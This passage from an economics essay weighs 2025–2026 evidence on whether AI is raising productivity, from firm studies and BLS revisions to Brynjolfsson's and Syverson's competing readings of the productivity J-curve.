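| Exploring AI | −1.1 points | **−4.4%** |
| Using it in some products or processes | −1.7 points | **−5.0%** |
| Using it at production scale | +2.8 points | −2.7% |
| Deep integration | **+5.7 points** | −3.1% |

Yu and colleagues report that profit margins follow a J-curve, with profitability 1–3% lower early in adoption and about 6% higher with deep adoption. This pattern is fragile because it appears only among companies outside the technology sector, and just 19 of those reached the top score. The early dip is also no longer statistically significant when the researchers compare companies within the same sector and year.

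Revenue per employee is a closer measure of productivity, and it never rises above its starting level. Yu and colleagues conclude that AI has no significant link to productivity, although they estimate a significant fall of 4–5% in the early stages. That fall could be an adjustment loss. It could equally come from employees doing redesign work that earns no revenue yet, or from companies turning to AI when sales per employee are already weak. The researchers stress that all their results are associations, so higher margins at deep adopters may mean that profitable companies can afford more AI.

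### Faster work without more output

Data from inside firms can show where a productivity gain gets lost. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracks software development at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of code, task lists and calendars. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the study could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all. The estimates are causal if both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton defend that assumption by arguing that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption for reasons unrelated to a firm's growth.

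AI agents, which can carry out long coding tasks with little supervision, raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of code changes submitted for review by 23%. Yet the number of finished pieces of work that firms put into use did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Much of the extra code got stuck in review, where reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. This is the kind of bottleneck that Frey describes. It limited the gain, but the estimated effect on finished work was still small and positive, so there is no sign of a dip like the one in the factories.

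Chen and Stratton also checked for one form of mismeasurement. If AI had led firms to take on bigger tasks, a simple count of tasks would understate the increase in output. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average. The shortfall in output therefore seems real, at least in quantity. Their results can't settle whether it is temporary. Firms might redesign or automate review and get the rest of the gain, which would make this an implementation lag, or using AI might always require careful checking.

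Danish data show a similar gap between changes inside workplaces and what appears in official records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could strongly affect, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the tools arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Employment also did not change at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. As in the software study, the results can be read as causal only if outcomes for the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

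Employers had nonetheless begun to reorganize. Where they encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. About 17% of users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard interpret this as the trough of a J-curve, when firms have invested in training and integration but have yet to see results.

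Humlum and Vestergaard have good evidence for the investment, but they cannot observe a trough in productivity. Earnings could stay flat because AI has raised output little, or because employers have kept the gains. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other work, which may or may not have been valuable. Sales figures could help distinguish these possibilities, but the company accounts available to the researchers stopped in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

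## Whether AI shows in US productivity statistics in 2026

Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's effect had begun to show in national statistics, around the time that nine in ten executives were reporting no effect from AI on their own firms. Carrigan quotes the central passage in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of the jobs that US employers added in 2025 by about 403,000, but GDP still seemed to be growing quickly, at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. If employers had produced as much with fewer workers, output per worker must have been higher than previously thought. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. According to Ma, he added that several more periods of strong growth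 would be needed to confirm a trend.

### The official figure for 2025

Removing 403,000 jobs from a US payroll total of roughly 160 million raises output per worker by about 0.25%, which explains little of the jump from 1.4% to 2.7%. The rest of Brynjolfsson's case depended on strong output, and the 3.7% was only a running forecast of fourth-quarter GDP growth.

The first official estimates were lower, and later ones were lower still. They cover the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three-quarters of GDP and excludes farms, government, nonprofits and households. The table compares the first estimates, from the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), with those in the August edition.

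| Nonfarm business sector | March estimate | August estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity, 2025 average over 2024 average | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Labor productivity, fourth quarter of 2025 over a year earlier | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Labor productivity, fourth quarter alone, annual rate | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Output, fourth quarter alone, annual rate | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7% for productivity growth in 2025 was close to the first official figure for growth between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025. But growth for a year is more commonly stated as an annual average, which was 2.1%. That was 50% faster than in his baseline decade, so "nearly double" was too strong.

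The official data also show no clear take-off in 2025. Annual average productivity growth slowed from 3.0% in 2024, while growth from fourth quarter to fourth quarter rose slightly, from 2.3% in 2024 to 2.5% in 2025. The data are better evidence of three fairly good years, starting with 2.0% growth in 2023, than of a sudden change in 2025.

These numbers may still be revised. The official figure for 2024 was 2.7% when Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) appeared, and later revisions raised it by 0.3 percentage points. That is a large change when the dispute is about an acceleration of less than one point.

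### Building AI and using it

The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarized the main objections to the February claim: the data were noisy, causation was hard to prove, and GDP might be growing because companies were building AI infrastructure. It also noted that Brynjolfsson had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

Construction can raise output per hour without making anyone better at an existing job. Suppose 100 people each produce one unit of output. If one more person starts installing servers and adds three units, output per person rises by about 2%, to 103/101, even though the first 100 work as before.

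The new equipment can then raise labor productivity again, because people usually produce more per hour when they have more machines to work with. RAND, a US research organization, warns that a temporary surge in investment can therefore give a misleading picture of long-term growth. TFP avoids that problem, but it can still rise simply because business is brisk, unless economists also adjust for utilization, or how hard people and machines are being worked.

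Some forecasters already expect AI to raise productivity. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which had cut its productivity forecast during the slump of the 2010s, included gains from AI in its main forecast for the first time. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the government is now counting on those gains to offset the costs of trade barriers and immigration restrictions. If the gains don't arrive, these policies will cost far more than advertised.

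### Syverson's assessment in August

Syverson was more cautious than his co-author. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, he wrote that it was not yet possible to tell from a balanced reading of the data whether AI was affecting national productivity, or by how much.

Syverson first set aside the pandemic, when output per hour jumped and then fell back. He thought most of that swing came from changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. When restaurants close, for instance, their relatively low-output jobs drop out of the national average, which rises even if nobody produces more. He therefore measured growth from mid-2022, after the swing had ended. Productivity had since grown by about 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s.

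The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures from the end of 2019, before the pandemic, and gets 2.1% a year up to mid-2026, almost the same as his higher figure. This suggests that he didn't get that figure by starting from a low point. The 2.1% rate is also the average since 1947, so "boom" overstates what has so far been a return to the usual US pace after a slow decade.

The difference would still matter if it lasted. Syverson calculated that after ten years it would make GDP per person 7% higher than otherwise:

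1.022¹⁰ ÷ 1.015¹⁰ = 1.243 ÷ 1.161 ≈ 1.07

The calculation assumes that people would work the same number of hours either way. Syverson called such a gain substantial but "hardly unprecedented", since growth was faster in 1995–2004 and exceeded 2.5% a year for a decade or longer after some earlier technologies.

Syverson doubted that AI had started the acceleration on its own. ChatGPT did not exist in mid-2022, and investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic, and the timing of that change matches the acceleration better. Workers who move to more productive firms raise average productivity without new technology. But AI could have begun to contribute later, and he noted that by 2025 spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to be obvious in national investment figures.

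That spending probably does not directly account for most of the acceleration. In March, Anton Korinek pointed out that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, over three times as much as a few years earlier. The increase of more than $200 billion is about 0.7% of US GDP. After four years of growth at 2.2% instead of 1.5%, output per hour is nearly 3% higher than it would otherwise have been. Even if the four companies had spent all the money in the US and needed no extra labor, the increase would explain less than a third of that gain. Spending by other companies would raise the share, while imported chips and construction workers' hours would lower it. Syverson also noted that TFP followed the same pattern as labor productivity, which is evidence that extra equipment is not the whole explanation.

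Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had earlier found a similar acceleration. They estimated that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, labor productivity rose about 1.9 percentage points more than its 2015–2019 trend, or roughly 0.7 points a year. That gap reflects every cause of the change in growth, although it is sometimes attributed to AI.

### Do the industries that use AI most improve most?

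If AI is behind the acceleration, productivity should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. To test this, Syverson measured each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2007–19 and 2019–25 as its productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. He then compared the change in each sector's contribution with the share of its firms that used AI in 2025, weighted by employment. Information, finance and professional services had the highest adoption, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants had the lowest.

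Sectors that used more AI tended to show bigger productivity improvements, but the correlation was weak enough, given the small number of sectors, that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, because its productivity growth sped up a great deal although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation was more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson said that dropping retail meant "treading on thin statistical ice", and he was right to be wary, because removing the sector that fits a theory worst will nearly always make the theory look better.

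Treating the link as an effect of AI has two further problems. The later period starts in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT, so a sector that benefited from remote work in 2020 could look like a beneficiary of AI. The measure also weights sectors by size. If productivity growth rises by one percentage point in both a sector with 10% of all hours and a sector with 2%, the first adds five times as much to national growth, even if AI helped both equally. The measure is therefore better suited to explaining the national total than to showing whether adopters improved. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the 2025 results of its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, which let economists repeat the comparison with the effect of added equipment removed.

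The clearest acceleration is in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. In February, as Ma reported, Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics had inferred that AI was making a large contribution, since output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell.

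This would be expected if programmers were among the first to benefit, but the same sector also sells AI. A model developer whose revenue doubles while its staff grows by a tenth raises the sector's output per hour even if its customers gain nothing from the product. Syverson and his co-authors were writing about a general purpose technology, so their argument requires gains among the customers too. Manufacturing shows little sign of them so far. Its productivity has grown by only 0.5% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though that is up from 0.1% in the previous business cycle.

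### The Federal Reserve staff's view

In November, Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity growth had been small and that the recent pickup probably reflected factors that came before generative AI spread. They found that adoption was rising rapidly, but most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Such limited use seems unlikely to have already added 0.7 points a year to economy-wide growth.

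The same economists still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They think it has the features of a general purpose technology, and that growth may rise further as companies build data centers and learn to use AI better. So they reject Brynjolfsson's reading of the recent data but accept much of what he, Rock and Syverson argued in 2017. A small effect so far fits an implementation lag better than the take-off Brynjolfsson announced.

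Executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), which also finds that AI's effects are unclear in national data. Executives have a reason to tell investors that an expensive technology is working, so these remarks add little to the surveys in which most executives reported no effect.

### Growth since February, and a bet

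Brynjolfsson had asked for several more periods of sustained growth, and three quarters of data have since come out. Labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, by the August estimate. The second quarter's figure was revised from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the third quarter's was 3.6%, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates swing widely. They are also annualized, so output per hour rose by about 0.9% during the third quarter itself.

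Growth over a full year is steadier, and it has slowed a little. In the third quarter, productivity was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth over the year to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5%. The faster pace that Syverson described has continued, but growth has not sped up further since Brynjolfsson's op-ed.

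Brynjolfsson also has a public bet on the outcome with Robert Gordon, the economist who took the weak productivity record of the 2010s as a sign that the computer boom had been a one-off. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by one of Brynjolfsson's co-founders, Brynjolfsson wins if private nonfarm business productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

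He is ahead, with growth averaging 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Times of Oman. That is a total rise of about 16% over six and three-quarter years, while averaging 1.8% a year for the full decade would require about 20%. For him to win, productivity needs to grow by only about 1% a year until the end of 2029, so even a return to the slow 1.5% growth of the 2010s would be enough.

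A win for Brynjolfsson would count against Gordon's pessimism, but it would be weak evidence about AI, because the bet is on productivity growth, whatever its cause. Part of Brynjolfsson's lead also dates from before ChatGPT. Productivity grew 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026 and 2.2% a year after mid-2022, which implies roughly 2% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2022, already faster than in the 2010s.

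### Why fast growth need not be the recovery phase

Brynjolfsson took strong growth in 2025 as a sign that the US was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve. But in his model with Rock and Syverson, the phase depends on whether investment in AI is still growing faster than the capital stock, not on the published growth rate. Carollo and colleagues found that spending on data centers had risen sharply and would probably keep rising. If firms' unmeasured spending on training and redesign is growing with it, measured growth in 2026 is too low and the recovery phase has not yet begun.

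A company can benefit from earlier AI investment while increasing its unmeasured investment. Suppose AI lets its production staff make 4% more per hour, and in the same year the company moves 1% of them to redesigning how it works. Its measured output per hour rises by about 3%. This rise partly reflects the payoff from earlier investment, but it understates the true gain because the company's unmeasured investment is still increasing.

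Something similar seems to have happened in the computer boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated from share prices that official figures understated TFP growth by almost 0.6 percentage points a year in 1995–2004, when growth was the fastest in decades.

The reasoning is weaker for AI because the model infers hidden investment from measured investment. That made sense when the firms buying computers were mostly the ones reorganizing around them. Now a handful of technology companies build most of the data centers, while their customers have to train workers and redesign how they work. Data-center spending could soar while those customers change very little, and the statistics would then miss much less investment than the model implies. Spending could also level off just as customers begin to reorganize in earnest. Measured growth would then be too low when the model, which relies on data-center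 spending, predicts that it should be too high.

Nobody yet has a good measure of how much work American firms are putting into reorganizing themselves around AI. Syverson's view that it is too early to place AI on the productivity J-curve is therefore more defensible than Brynjolfsson's view that the harvest phase is beginning.
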